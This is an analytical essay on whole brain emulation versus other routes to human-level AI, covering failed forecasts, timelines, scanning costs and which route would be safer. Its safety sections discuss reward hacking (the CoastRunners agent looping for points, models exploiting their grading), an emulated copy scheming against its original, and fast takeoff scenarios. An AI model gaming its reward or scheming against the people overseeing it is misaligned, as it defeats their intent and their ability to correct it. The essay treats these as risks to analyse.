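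That last position is consistent. Suppose someone in 2014 expected emulation in 2064 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and AI in 2075 with a standard deviation of 30. If the dates are independent, the earlier formula for order still gives AI about a 37% chance of coming first. So people who thought AI was the less predictable route should have given it a substantial chance of coming first, even if they expected it to take longer.

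By 2023 the emulation community had largely stopped expecting emulation to arrive first. Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023) noted that many people had come to expect general AI sooner. The organisers asked whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough to change the order, which suggests they thought it was behind.

### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

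Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed computer models of brain tissue, beginning with the rat. In 2009 he told an audience in Oxford that his team could build a human brain in ten years.

His claims in print were vaguer. In Scientific American, Markram (2012) described a virtual brain that would run on supercomputers and include all the data neuroscientists had gathered. Researchers could use it in place of a real brain to study autism or test drugs. According to a summary printed with the article, digital brains might by 2020 represent the workings of "a single brain cell or even the whole brain". Researchers already had good models of single cells in 2012, so only the whole-brain part of the forecast was bold, and it did not come true.

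In 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project, which Markram led, for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow approach. The project changed its leadership in 2015 and turned towards shared data, software and computing services. It ended in 2023, having cost about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a digital research platform called EBRAINS and better neuromorphic computers, but no simulation of a whole human brain that behaved like a real one.

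Blue Brain's best-known result was a 2015 simulation of a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million connections. A human brain has almost three million times as many neurons. The project closed at the end of 2024.

These projects are strong evidence against Markram's dates but much weaker evidence against emulation itself. Blue Brain worked out typical wiring from samples of many rats instead of scanning and copying one brain, so by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition it was building a generic model of brain tissue. The Human Brain Project gave up its original aim after two years and spread its money over more than a hundred institutions. Neither project tested whether a complete scan plus good recordings would be enough to emulate a brain.

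A contributor to the 2014 reading group predicted that heavy funding for the Human Brain Project and similar work would make progress faster than exponential, as it had for DNA sequencing. The cost of mapping neurons has fallen far more slowly than the cost of sequencing did, which counts against this popular argument. Money could speed up sequencing directly because laboratories already agreed on what they had to produce, whereas brain modellers did not yet agree on what they needed to measure.

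### Milestones that came out of order

Forecasts of narrower abilities are easier to score than forecasts of the routes. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 participants at a 2009 conference on general AI when AI would reach three milestones. Müller and Bostrom report the year by which the typical respondent gave each milestone an even chance of being reached.

| Milestone | Even chance by | What happened |
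|---|---|---|
| Pass the school exams of a nine-year-old | 2030 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
| Pass the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which | 2040 | In five-minute chats in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time |
| Do research worthy of a Nobel Prize | 2045 | Arguably in 2026, in mathematics |

The respondents had the order right, on a reasonable reading of the results, but the gaps were wrong. They expected about fifteen years between the school exams and the prize-worthy research, and AI took about three. A long interval between an easy milestone and a hard one would have given people time to prepare. (A stricter Turing test, with expert judges and hours of conversation, might still be beyond current models.)

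Researchers in a larger survey got the order itself wrong. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers about 32 milestones, with a few dozen answering on each. The median researcher expected that in about six years a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, and that AI would take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for American and Canadian students. Robots in 2022 were still much slower than shop workers, but AI systems reached the top standard on Putnam problems in 2025, about 25 years early. AI could also write a good school essay several years before 2026, the date the researchers expected.

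AI was earlier than forecast on tasks where developers had plenty of text to train on or answers that a computer could check, and later on tasks that needed data on physical movement. A survey that asked only for dates could not reveal this pattern, and moving every date earlier or later by the same amount would not have corrected the errors.

The people Sandberg and Bostrom polled in 2011 made a related mistake about warning signs. When asked which milestone would show that human-level AI was within five years, they gave 24 different answers. About a third included emulating a brain, usually that of a mouse, dog or monkey, and others named a machine as intelligent as a rat or an ape. These answers assumed that AI would match other animals before it matched people. Language models advanced without following that order, and no one has yet emulated a mouse brain, so anyone waiting for that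 milestone would have had no warning.

In 2011, one respondent named "AI mathematicians as good as the best human mathematicians" as a sufficient sign. If AI's mathematical results of 2026 meet that description, this person's forecast can be checked by about 2031.

### What went wrong, and would better data have helped?

Many early plans for emulation treated hardware as the main obstacle, and it was the most common bottleneck in Sandberg's simulation. Yet the Fudan team had enough hardware for a model of human size and still had to guess most of the wiring. Better trend data would have exposed this error. Recording of living neurons has improved by about 30% a year since 2008, or about 23-fold by 2020. Getting from the largest recordings of 2008 to a whole human brain required at least a ten-million-fold improvement. Even a very rough estimate of that trend would have ruled out Markram's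 date, unless someone found a way to do without the recordings. But few people were keeping track, and Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reported no known comprehensive evaluation of emulation since the 2008 roadmap.

Forecasters who relied on the price of computing were following one of the best-recorded trends in technology, so more data on it would not have helped them. They lacked evidence of how much computing a human-level program needs, or how much better a program gets when it has more. Developers first measured a reliable link between computing power and the performance of language models in about 2020, when they published the scaling laws. Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. That prediction now looks good, and perhaps even late, but he expected much of the necessary insight to come from studying the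 brain. He was partly lucky, and he was also following a trend that turned out to matter more for machine learning than for the brain research he was counting on.

Hanson's percentages suffered more from the same weakness, because nobody could measure what the researchers were estimating, whereas computing at least had a real scale. Collecting the same guesses from a thousand AI researchers would have made the average more precise without solving this problem.

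Almost nobody in these polls foresaw how much money would go into one route. The Human Brain Project spent about €600 million in ten years, and in 2025 buyers spent that much on AI chips in less than two days. Cost curves cannot predict such a surge because they forecast the price of a calculation, not how many calculations investors will pay for.

A record of the computing used to train AI systems would have been more useful, but only after several years. Epoch AI dates the rapid growth from about 2010. When Müller and Bostrom sent out their questionnaire, the record would have contained two or three yearly changes, too few to estimate the error with Farmer and Lafond's formula. By 2016, when Hanson's book appeared, it would have contained six. A careful forecaster could then have seen that computing for AI was growing several-fold a year, although analysts did not begin to chart this widely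 until about 2018. The record still would not have shown whether investors would keep paying for that growth.

The hardest error to prevent was the belief that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. In 2005, 26 technology experts estimated when both the computing power and the scientific knowledge would exist to build machines equivalent to the brain. Their median answer was 2085, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*. The following year, organisers of a conference marking fifty years of AI research asked separately about understanding and about machines, and Müller and Bostrom later published the answers. Of 89 people, 49% thought that within fifty years we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Only 19% of 123 people thought machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence by then.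 Although different numbers of people answered the two questions, the results show fairly clearly that respondents expected understanding to come well before the machines.

Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that builders could emulate a brain without knowing how it thinks. Machine learning turned out to have the same advantage, and developers could use it sooner. They can train a network successfully even though they understand its inner workings poorly. Emulation has needed more understanding than its supporters hoped, because modellers still do not know many of the rules by which a neuron's connections change.

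The 2014 reading group came close to seeing this. One contributor asked whether deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, could reach human-level AI with only modest new theory. The contributor wrote that the general view was "probably not", but also observed that deep learning in 2014 used few theoretical ideas that it had lacked in 1999. Its results had improved enormously over those fifteen years, mostly because researchers had more data and faster computers. Anyone could have checked that trend at the time, and it should have raised the odds for a route that needed little new understanding. Even with the longer record we have now, we cannot quite establish that the improvement will continue to human level.

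## Could brain emulation still come first, or soon follow AI?

Few forecasters now expect emulation to come first. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 434 people had answered *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) by October 2025, and together they put the chance at 1%. Eth, who mapped the technologies behind the routes, used to be much more optimistic but now puts it at about 3%.

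Eth explained his change of mind in a comment on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a small play-money betting market. He argued that because neurons evolved, they probably affect one another through many side channels that no engineer would have included, and modellers would have to find and test them all. Other researchers could use the same findings to build neuromorphic AI once they understood the general principles, without waiting for the details. Emulation would therefore come first only if neuroscientists learned enough to copy a brain before anyone learned enough to build something that works like one.

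Most of Eth's 3% comes from futures in which AI takes a long time, and the market's question assumes such a future. Traders gave a 38% chance that someone will have emulated a human brain by 2053 if nobody has built another kind of human-level AI by then, and Eth gave about 2.5%. In Sandberg's simulation, about 20% of all scenarios have an emulation by 2053. But human-level AI may well arrive long before 2053. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't arrive by then, emulation has only about a 4% chance of coming first by 2053 even with the traders' figure, and 2% with Sandberg's.

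### If machine learning stalls

Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, argues for preparing for a stall in AI progress. He starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought human-level AI would come this decade or perhaps not for a long time. Aschenbrenner argued that we are unsure how many tenfold increases in effective computing power human-level AI needs, and that the 2020s would bring roughly ten, compared with one or one and a half per decade from Moore's law at its best.

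Much of this growth can happen only once. Companies can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending $100 billion or more on a cluster of chips, but after that their spending cannot grow much faster than the economy. At 2% a year, spending would take 116 years to grow tenfold. Specialising chips for AI is also a one-time gain.

Koene thinks people have paid too little attention to the possibility that the scale-up fails. If clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion don't produce human-level AI, he argues, larger ones probably won't be worth their cost, and it would be cheaper to hire human researchers. Progress would then depend on new ideas, which might have to come from studying the brain. He favours emulation over neuroscience in general because he wants researchers to learn how the brain's algorithms work together. Detailed scans of a particular brain would let them follow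 one thought through its circuits instead of relying on correlations.

So far the scale-up has continued. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, with growth slowing from 106% to 60%. Aschenbrenner was right that this kind of growth has to end, because $1.5 trillion is more than 1% of the world economy and six more doublings would take up most of it.

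It is too early to say whether the scale-up will fail. At 2025 prices, enough H100 chips to match the computing power of Colossus 2 would cost about $39 billion. If the cost of the largest cluster doubles every ten months, as its power capacity has, it will reach $100 billion in early 2028 and $1 trillion in late 2030. AI has become useful for research at well below Koene's price range, so a complete stall is less likely than it looked in 2024.

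Koene's argument also supports neuromorphic AI more than emulation. If machine learning stalled and brain research supplied the missing ideas, engineers would probably put them into a program long before anyone had a working copy of a human brain. His argument is a reason to study brains closely, but emulation would come first only if those ideas turned out to be useless without all the details of the brain.

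### If governments halt AI

An international halt could delay both de novo AI and neuromorphic AI, but it would have to last about 22 years to reach even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, the late 2040s. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (djbinder, 2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, assumes that a halt is equally likely to collapse in any month. On that assumption, a halt with an expected length of ten years has an 11% chance of lasting 22 years, and one with an expected length of 30 years has a 48% chance.

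The halt would also have to exempt emulation. A limit on data centre size might block it, because a human emulation would probably need about 20,000 high-end GPUs. Governments would have to allow detailed brain research while stopping anyone from using the results to build neuromorphic AI, and that restriction would be hard to enforce.

### If brain mapping gets AI's money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, which is fewer than a single large AI company employs. djbinder guesses that the field receives a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes one of the field's larger recent projects. The four technology companies spent $19 million every 12 minutes in the third quarter.

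Neuroscience as a whole has more money, but little of it is for emulation. The budget of the BRAIN Initiative, the main American programme for brain technology, peaked at $680 million in 2023. The programme received $429 million for 2026 (Society for Neuroscience, 2026), and it will lose $195 million in 2027 because one of its funding streams is ending (The Transmitter, *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*). Private donors are funding Stanford's digital brain, which is not an emulation, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount, The Transmitter reports.

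More money would help with scanning. djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years and cost around $100 billion. Combining the best method of swelling tissue with the fastest light microscopes would cut this to about 16,000 machine-years and perhaps $4 billion, which the four technology companies spend in less than two days. Nobody has yet combined the two techniques at the resolution needed.

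But a small field cannot spend a large sum well right away. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times emulation's current annual funding, and new laboratories need years to hire and train people. djbinder expects that much money to have almost no useful effect if human-level AI is less than five years away.

Some people think a concentrated effort could be much faster. The researcher davidad presented a plan for one at a Foresight Institute workshop. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue with Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses the plan, which the dialogue's organiser called "huge if true". One question it covers is whether barcoding neurons could be the bottleneck. Barcoding techniques have improved, but nobody has used them to map a whole mammalian brain.

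Funding on the scale AI receives would help brain emulation most during a long stall or halt in AI development, when researchers would have time to use it. Such funding is also more likely then, because investors would be looking for an alternative. Without a stall or halt, researchers would have to fit decades of biology research into the few years that most AI forecasts now leave.

### How soon could emulation follow AI?

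Human-level AI could bring emulation forward by decades. If *L* is the time AI would need to produce an emulation, then

*T*(emulation) = min(*T*(unaided), *T*(AI) + *L*),

where *T*(unaided) is the date when people would have managed it without such AI. If AI arrives in 2030 and *L* is five years, emulation arrives in 2035.

djbinder estimates *L* by asking what would remain to be done if AI could handle all the thinking. The work has three stages:

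1. **Learn how neurons change (3 to 12 months).** A scan cannot show this, so researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them and measure what had changed. Each batch takes one to three months to mature. If simulations of the molecules inside neurons can replace most of the experiments, two batches might be enough, one to work out the rules and one to check them. Otherwise the project might need four.
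2. **Test the method on a mouse (2 to 4 months).** Researchers would scan a mouse's brain, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with the animal's. They would probably need more than one attempt.
3. **Scan a human brain (2 to 4 months).** Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each, then swell, stain and photograph every block. AI would trace the neurons and assemble the model.

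The mouse test requires knowing the rules for how neurons change, and nobody should destroy a human brain to scan it before the method works on mice. The stages therefore run mostly in sequence and take 7 to 20 months in total. djbinder puts the most optimistic total at about six months and thinks more than a year is more realistic.

| Stage | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
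|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons change | Choosing experiments, simulating molecules | Growing neurons |
| Testing on a mouse | Tracing neurons, finding errors in the model | Preparing and scanning tissue, observing behaviour |
| Scanning a human brain | Tracing neurons, designing microscopes | Chemical treatment, building and running microscopes |

When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. Good enough AI would reduce that expert time to almost nothing, but each block of tissue would still need four or five days of treatment and imaging.

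More equipment can shorten the scan. If the scan takes 16,000 machine-years, finishing it in two to four months would require roughly 50,000 to 100,000 microscopes. Manufacturers now make a few hundred similar research microscopes a year. djbinder thinks the machines are simple enough to mass-produce during the earlier stages, which would give factories 5 to 16 months. That seems possible for a government or a very rich company, but it is far from the default. Even with unlimited equipment, the chemistry would take several weeks.

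### Could it be slower, or faster?

Besides chemistry, Schons gives other reasons to doubt that AI could speed up the whole project. Brain research depends on skills that people learn over years in the lab and rarely write down. Equipment is expensive, and research on human brain tissue raises ethical questions that take time to settle. AI that could control robots well, or coach technicians through each step, might make up for the shortage of skills, but it could do less about the need for permission to study human tissue.

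He worries most that researchers may discover they need to label hundreds of kinds of molecule in each neuron. Current methods label four to six per imaging pass, and up to about 20 with repeated staining. If an emulation needed 200 labels at five per pass, technicians would have to image the brain 40 times, so a three-month scan would take ten years with the same microscopes.

Failures would also add time. If the mouse emulation behaved wrongly because the rules for how neurons change were incomplete, the team would have to grow another batch of neurons, which takes one to three months, and repeat the mouse test, which takes two to four. Three such failures would extend the original 7 to 20 months to between 16 and 41.

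A faster result is easiest to imagine for a limited emulation with fixed connections. It couldn't learn, but building it wouldn't require the full rules for how neurons change. Skipping the work of finding those rules cuts the estimate to between four and eight months. djbinder expects such a model to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, long enough for a demonstration but not to do a job.

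Simulation might also replace most of the work with living neurons. Simulating the molecules in part of a neuron currently costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as a real experiment. But an experiment destroys the neuron and captures one moment, while a simulation records everything that happens. AI could make the simulation more efficient, but it can't make neurons mature much faster.

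A very capable AI might find a better way to scan brains. djbinder doubts it, because the scanner has to collect about two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of information about the connections in a particular brain, from details about 15 millionths of a millimetre across. Methods that leave the brain alive are far too coarse. This is a reasonable argument against a shortcut for copying a particular person, though djbinder admits to not having looked hard for one. The argument is weaker for a generic human brain, because researchers could pool data from many people and use AI to fill the gaps.

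### How much weight can the estimate bear?

The estimate depends most on how many measurements it takes to learn how neurons change. djbinder calculates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because researchers haven't worked out the full rules for how even one type of neuron changes, and the human brain has hundreds of types. If the rules also depend on hormones, sleep and neighbouring cells, researchers may not be able to learn them from neurons grown in a dish.

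The other main assumptions are that AI can do all the intellectual work from the first day, that someone spends around $10 billion at once, and that little goes wrong. Human-level AI might not meet the first assumption, because the memo assumes an AI well beyond the best human scientists. The figures are a rough calculation, best read as a minimum for an all-out effort. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the appendices behind them.

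Forecasters expect a longer wait. On another Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024), 76 people put the chance at 1% as of November 2025. Mind uploading usually means copying a particular person, which is harder than building a generic emulation. The forecast also has to include the chance that nobody tries. An emulation would cost something like $40,000 an hour, and by the time one was possible, AI would already do the same work far more cheaply. The main customers would therefore be scientists and people who wanted to be copied.

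Still, 1% seems too low if AI takes over scientific research. Five years is three times the memo's slowest total, which leaves room for several failed attempts. A lag of roughly three to ten years seems more plausible than one year, if someone with a lot of money wants an emulation and governments allow it.

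## Is it safer for one route to come first?

In an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of participants in a workshop on advanced AI thought that emulation would make the arrival of human-level AI safer (Salamon, 2011, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*). The workshop that followed the 2011 summit advised against speeding up emulation, even though its participants gave humanity only about a 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first. According to *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, their main reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) sooner, and so leave less time to prepare.

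The two groups' views may be compatible. Emulation could be the safer technology to have first and still be risky to pursue, if the research speeds up a more dangerous technology. Bostrom considered both possibilities in *Superintelligence*, and much of the later debate responds to him.

### Three supposed advantages of emulation

*Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's discussion of why emulation might be safer. One reason is that people already know a lot about how human minds behave. Salamon suggests using psychology to choose whom to emulate, and designing institutions to give emulations good incentives. Bostrom replies that people know much less about how modified emulations would behave, and that developers can design AI to be understood. Eth argues that brains tolerate small errors, so a slightly flawed emulation should still be safe, and that psychologists and psychiatrists could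 screen emulations for antisocial tendencies.

Screening works best for faults that show up at once. If the rules for how neurons change were slightly wrong, an emulation might pass every interview in its first week and then change in character over several months, as a person can on a long course of medication. Its makers would have to keep testing it for as long as it ran.

An emulation might also inherit human values. But Bostrom warned that copying a person's conscience may take a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to do a job, so the first useful emulations might be competent but unkind. He added that ordinary people are often not very nice. Eth answers that more people would want to copy someone much more ethical than themselves than someone much less ethical, and that the public would debate whom to choose. He admits that unethical people with the means could have themselves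 emulated.

Even a well-chosen person might not stay trustworthy. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* treats a faster copy of a person as proof that a more capable mind can share the aims of a less capable one. But the paper adds that the copy might scheme against the original, for instance if the original forced it to work.

The remaining argument is that emulation might bring a slower takeoff, meaning a slower rise from human-level AI to something far more capable. Emulations might need so much computing power that only a few could run at first, and they would mostly be faster or more numerous than people rather than smarter. Bostrom was not convinced that the takeoff would be slower. He also thought a slow takeoff had a drawback, because it would give rivals time to catch up and power might be divided among many competing groups. Eth points out that the world already has billions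 of human-level minds and none of them has taken over.

A million copies of one person might share a plan, though, which those billions of people do not. A contributor to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* also suggested that emulation might bring a sudden change because it would take a finished design from evolution, whereas most technologies improve gradually as engineers work out each improvement. The contributor compared this to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology, where better tools give you nothing until the lock opens. How sudden the change would be depends largely on how many emulations people could afford to run on the first day.

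### The second transition

If emulation came first, de novo AI would probably still follow. Eth agrees with Bostrom that the brain's design limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, while de novo AI has no such limit. The world would therefore go through a second transition, with its own risk of catastrophe. If de novo AI came first, Bostrom argued, emulation might still follow but would add little danger, because the more powerful technology would already exist.

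We can write this as a comparison of probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that de novo AI causes a catastrophe if it comes first. Let *e* be the chance that emulation causes one if it comes first, and *b* the chance that de novo AI then causes one in a world that already has emulations. Emulation first is safer if

1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) < *a*.

The left side is the chance of a catastrophe at either transition. Suppose *a* is 20% and *e* is 5%. It is then safer for emulation to come first only if *b* is below about 16%, so emulations have to lower the risk from AI by at least about a fifth. If *e* is 15%, *b* has to be below 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree that emulation is fairly safe can still disagree about which should come first.

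Bostrom gave several reasons to expect *b* to be lower than *a*. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over us. Controlling an AI is probably easier when the controllers' abilities are closer to its own. And whichever group led in emulation might extend its lead and so develop AI without rivals close behind. He concluded that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk is unclear once the second transition is included.

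### Would emulated people build AI more safely?

Eth thinks emulation would affect safety mainly through the second transition, and he expects that effect to be good. People could copy researchers who were unusually able and ethical, and the copies could think much faster than we do. Some methods of teaching human values to AI rely on people judging its behaviour, which limits how fast it can learn. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, a rate Eth takes from Hanson, could supply 1,000 times as many judgements per researcher in the same time. Eth argues that if such a team could not build AI safely, ordinary people would be even less likely to succeed.

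Salamon adds that fast emulations could watch over later AI systems, and that speed would change how researchers design them. To someone thinking 1,000 times faster than normal, a computer run that takes a day would seem to last almost three years, so researchers would have a good reason to work out a theory instead of relying on trial and error.

The hardware described earlier could not support either plan. An emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, so a team of 100 would cost $4 million an hour. The price might be much lower by the time emulation arrived, particularly if emulation came first because AI had stalled for decades. But cheaper chips would not by themselves make emulations 1,000 times faster, because thousands of processors would have to exchange signals ten times faster than a message now crosses a data centre. Emulations running at close to human speed would only add more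 workers to a safety team, at a high price.

Extra thinking time would also help careless developers. In the discussion of the 2011 workshop, one contributor argued that emulation would speed up safe and unsafe AI projects alike, so it would help only if people who cared about safety controlled most of the emulations. Another replied that a group with a lead in emulation would have no strong reason to rush to AI, since it would already have much of what AI could give it. The reply is persuasive if one cautious group has a long lead, but much weaker if several companies or governments get emulations within a year or two of each other.

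In a 2023 talk summarised by Foresight Institute, Hanson described what that competition might look like. He expected a change, in less than a decade, to an economy in which most emulations are copies of the most productive people and work long hours for subsistence wages. Eth sees both benefits and risks for safety in Hanson's account. The emulations would probably be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and there is at least weak evidence that they would cooperate better and prepare more carefully for disasters. But their economy would be much more competitive, and firms racing to build AI might treat safeguards as optional.

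The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), accepted Hanson's premise of cheap emulations for the sake of argument but still found his reasoning about their world not rigorous enough. The prediction of intense competition depends less on that reasoning than the predictions about emulations' character do. If firms can copy workers at will, wages tend to fall towards the cost of running a copy, and a firm that spends a tenth of its budget on safety has higher costs than one that spends nothing on it. Competition would also favour profitable emulations over ethical ones, so Eth's hope that people would choose to copy good people applies mainly to the early years, or to a world where governments control who gets copied.

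### What emulation research might produce first

Eth drew a curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. It starts fairly high with de novo AI, falls to its lowest point at neuromorphic AI, and rises to its highest point at emulation. The curve falls because AI becomes messier as it becomes more like a brain, which makes it harder to give it the values its makers want. It rises because an AI that is very close to a brain already has human values. Neuromorphic AI is messy but lacks those values, and Bostrom also thought it was the most dangerous of the three.

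Emulation researchers would probably learn enough to build neuromorphic AI before they could copy a whole person. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, says that people worried about AI risk, including him, have traditionally thought that getting emulation first would be desirable but, for this kind of reason, unrealistic. Suppose a project works out how the cortex learns but does not yet understand the circuits behind sympathy or fear. It could not yet emulate a person, but an AI company could use its findings to build a more capable system with no human conscience.

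Sandberg and Bostrom's original idea of copying a brain without understanding how it thinks would only partly avoid this problem. To make an emulation that can learn, modellers need to know the rules by which connections between neurons change, and those rules are probably what an AI developer would most like to know. An emulation with fixed connections would avoid the problem, but it could not hold a job or do research. Secrecy might help for a while, and one speaker at Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop stressed the need to keep technical insights about emulation confidential. But a project large enough to emulate a human would buy equipment from many suppliers and employ thousands of people, some of whom would eventually move to AI companies.

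Suppose, in the invented example, that *a* stays at 20% and *e* at 5%, but emulated people would lower *b* to 10%. The total risk with emulation first is then 14.5%, 5.5 percentage points lower than with de novo AI first. Suppose also that the risk is 30% if neuromorphic AI comes first, 10 points higher than with de novo AI. A research programme that makes both brain-based routes more likely to come first then reduces risk only if it adds more than about 1.8 times as much probability to emulation as to neuromorphic AI. Someone who expects most emulation projects to stall halfway would reject the programme, even if they thought a finished emulation would be very safe.

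Some kinds of brain research are more dangerous than others. Byrnes hopes that people will take a long time to reverse-engineer the cortex, yet he favours better brain mapping. According to a review of his essay on the Alignment Forum, maps would probably reveal more about the brain's system of reward and motivation than about its learning algorithms, and so would do more to help people give AI good values than to make it capable. In the Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes discusses a similar division between the brain's learning and "steering" systems, and whether an AI could have social instincts. If developers could copy the source of those instincts as well as the ability to learn, neuromorphic AI might be much safer than the bottom of Eth's curve suggests. Nobody has shown that they can, and companies have a stronger commercial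 reason to copy the ability to learn.

### AI that learns from human writing

Bostrom and Eth compared the routes with a different kind of de novo AI in mind from the kind that companies now build. Eth asked how anyone could write down values such as fairness or happiness in a form that a machine would understand. Today's leading systems are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can explain why an offer is unfair or a joke is cruel, so developers no longer have to define these ideas from scratch. But a model that can describe what people value may still not act on those values.

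When developers train a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, the model may learn to pursue the reward instead of what the reward was meant to encourage. Paul Christiano has raised this concern about models that exploit how they are graded.

OpenAI described a simple case in 2016, after training an AI agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it scored higher on average than human players without finishing the race. Unlike this agent, a language model has learned what a race is for, but that alone would not stop it from pursuing points if its training rewarded them.

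Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty and deceit, and a model can learn from those parts. Bostrom's doubt about copying people, that they are often not very nice, therefore applies to language models too.

Emulation looks better in one respect given the problem with rewards, because an emulation would begin with a person's actual motives and nobody would have to produce them through rewards. It would keep that advantage only if people left it mostly alone. A company that adjusted its emulations to work harder, or copied only the ones that earned the most, would be selecting for measured results much as AI developers do now. Modellers who lacked data on how neurons change might also use machine learning to fill the gaps, training the missing parts until the emulation behaved correctly. The more they relied on this, the more the emulation would resemble a language model trained to imitate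 someone, and the weaker the argument would be that it must share that person's values.

De novo AI has also lost the advantage of being designed to be understood, because developers now train networks instead of designing them in detail. Developers can still read every number in a network while it runs, which nobody can do with a living brain. But they could do the same with an emulation.

Language models are also hard to place on Eth's curve, which measures only similarity to the brain, because they write like people but are not built like them. Training on human text probably makes de novo AI safer than Eth assumed, though training by reward may undo some of that benefit. The case for emulation is therefore weaker than it was in 2017, but it still exists. It now depends on whether a copied person would have more reliable motives than a system that has learned about people, and whether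 the difference would justify the much higher cost.

### Which part arrives last

The order in which a route's parts become ready may matter as much for safety as which route comes first. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone develops the software. As soon as one system works, its owners can run many copies, or run some very fast. If the software comes first, the earliest systems are expensive and remain rare until computers get cheaper.

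Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarises an argument he and Carl Shulman had presented at a conference that early AI should bring a gentler transition than late AI. If computing power is the bottleneck, human-level AI will arrive when a rich project can barely afford to run it, and the growth of hardware will then limit how fast it spreads. If the bottleneck is a rare insight, hardware will keep improving until someone has that insight, and capability may then explode almost at once. Sandberg and Shulman thought a late, sudden breakthrough would be especially dangerous, because after years of disappointment few people would be prepared, and whoever made the breakthrough would gain a great deal by moving first.

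Sandberg's 2014 simulation applies the same idea to emulation. When hardware is ready last, researchers can emulate small animals for years before they can afford the hardware to emulate a human, so everyone can see human emulation coming. When neuroscience is last, a breakthrough may come suddenly in a field that most people had stopped watching. When scanning is last, people may make many copies of the few brains they have scanned.

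He also calculated how many emulations $1 million would buy at the moment of success. When hardware was the last requirement met, it would buy between a thousandth of an emulation and one. When scanning or neuroscience was last, the densest half of the scenarios stayed below 1,000 emulations, but the upper tail ran to several billion or more. Those extreme results came from scenarios in which the brain turned out to be unexpectedly simple after decades of progress in computing, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. Electricity might also slow the spread of early emulations, because some would have needed more power than the whole world generated in 2010, though late ones could run on very little.

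More recent figures show how much the overhang depends on the kind of hardware. The chips for one human emulation would have cost about $520 million in 2025. The table is based on the hardware requirement staying the same and the price falling at either of the two rates described earlier.

| Year the first emulation works | Emulations per $1 million, if price follows computing speed (49% more per dollar each year) | Emulations per $1 million, if price follows memory (9% more per dollar each year) |
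|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 6 | 0.01 |
| 2060 | 2,200 | 0.04 |

On the faster trend, a breakthrough in 2060 would let a medium-sized company run thousands of emulated workers within weeks. On the slower one, a single emulation would still cost about $25 million, and there would be almost no overhang. Because emulations need so much memory, a late breakthrough may be less explosive than in Sandberg's simulation. Data transfer also limits how fast each emulation can think, so any spare hardware would mostly go to running more copies.

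Biological data now seem to be the main obstacle to emulation, so hardware probably won't be the last part to arrive. This makes the long warning that Sandberg associated with hardware arriving last less likely. Scanning might still give people some warning. If someone learned tomorrow how to turn a scan into a working mind, they would have no complete scan of a human brain to use, and making one would take thousands of microscopes. Emulation would arrive most suddenly if laboratories had already scanned several human brains in enough detail and lacked only a good model of the neuron.

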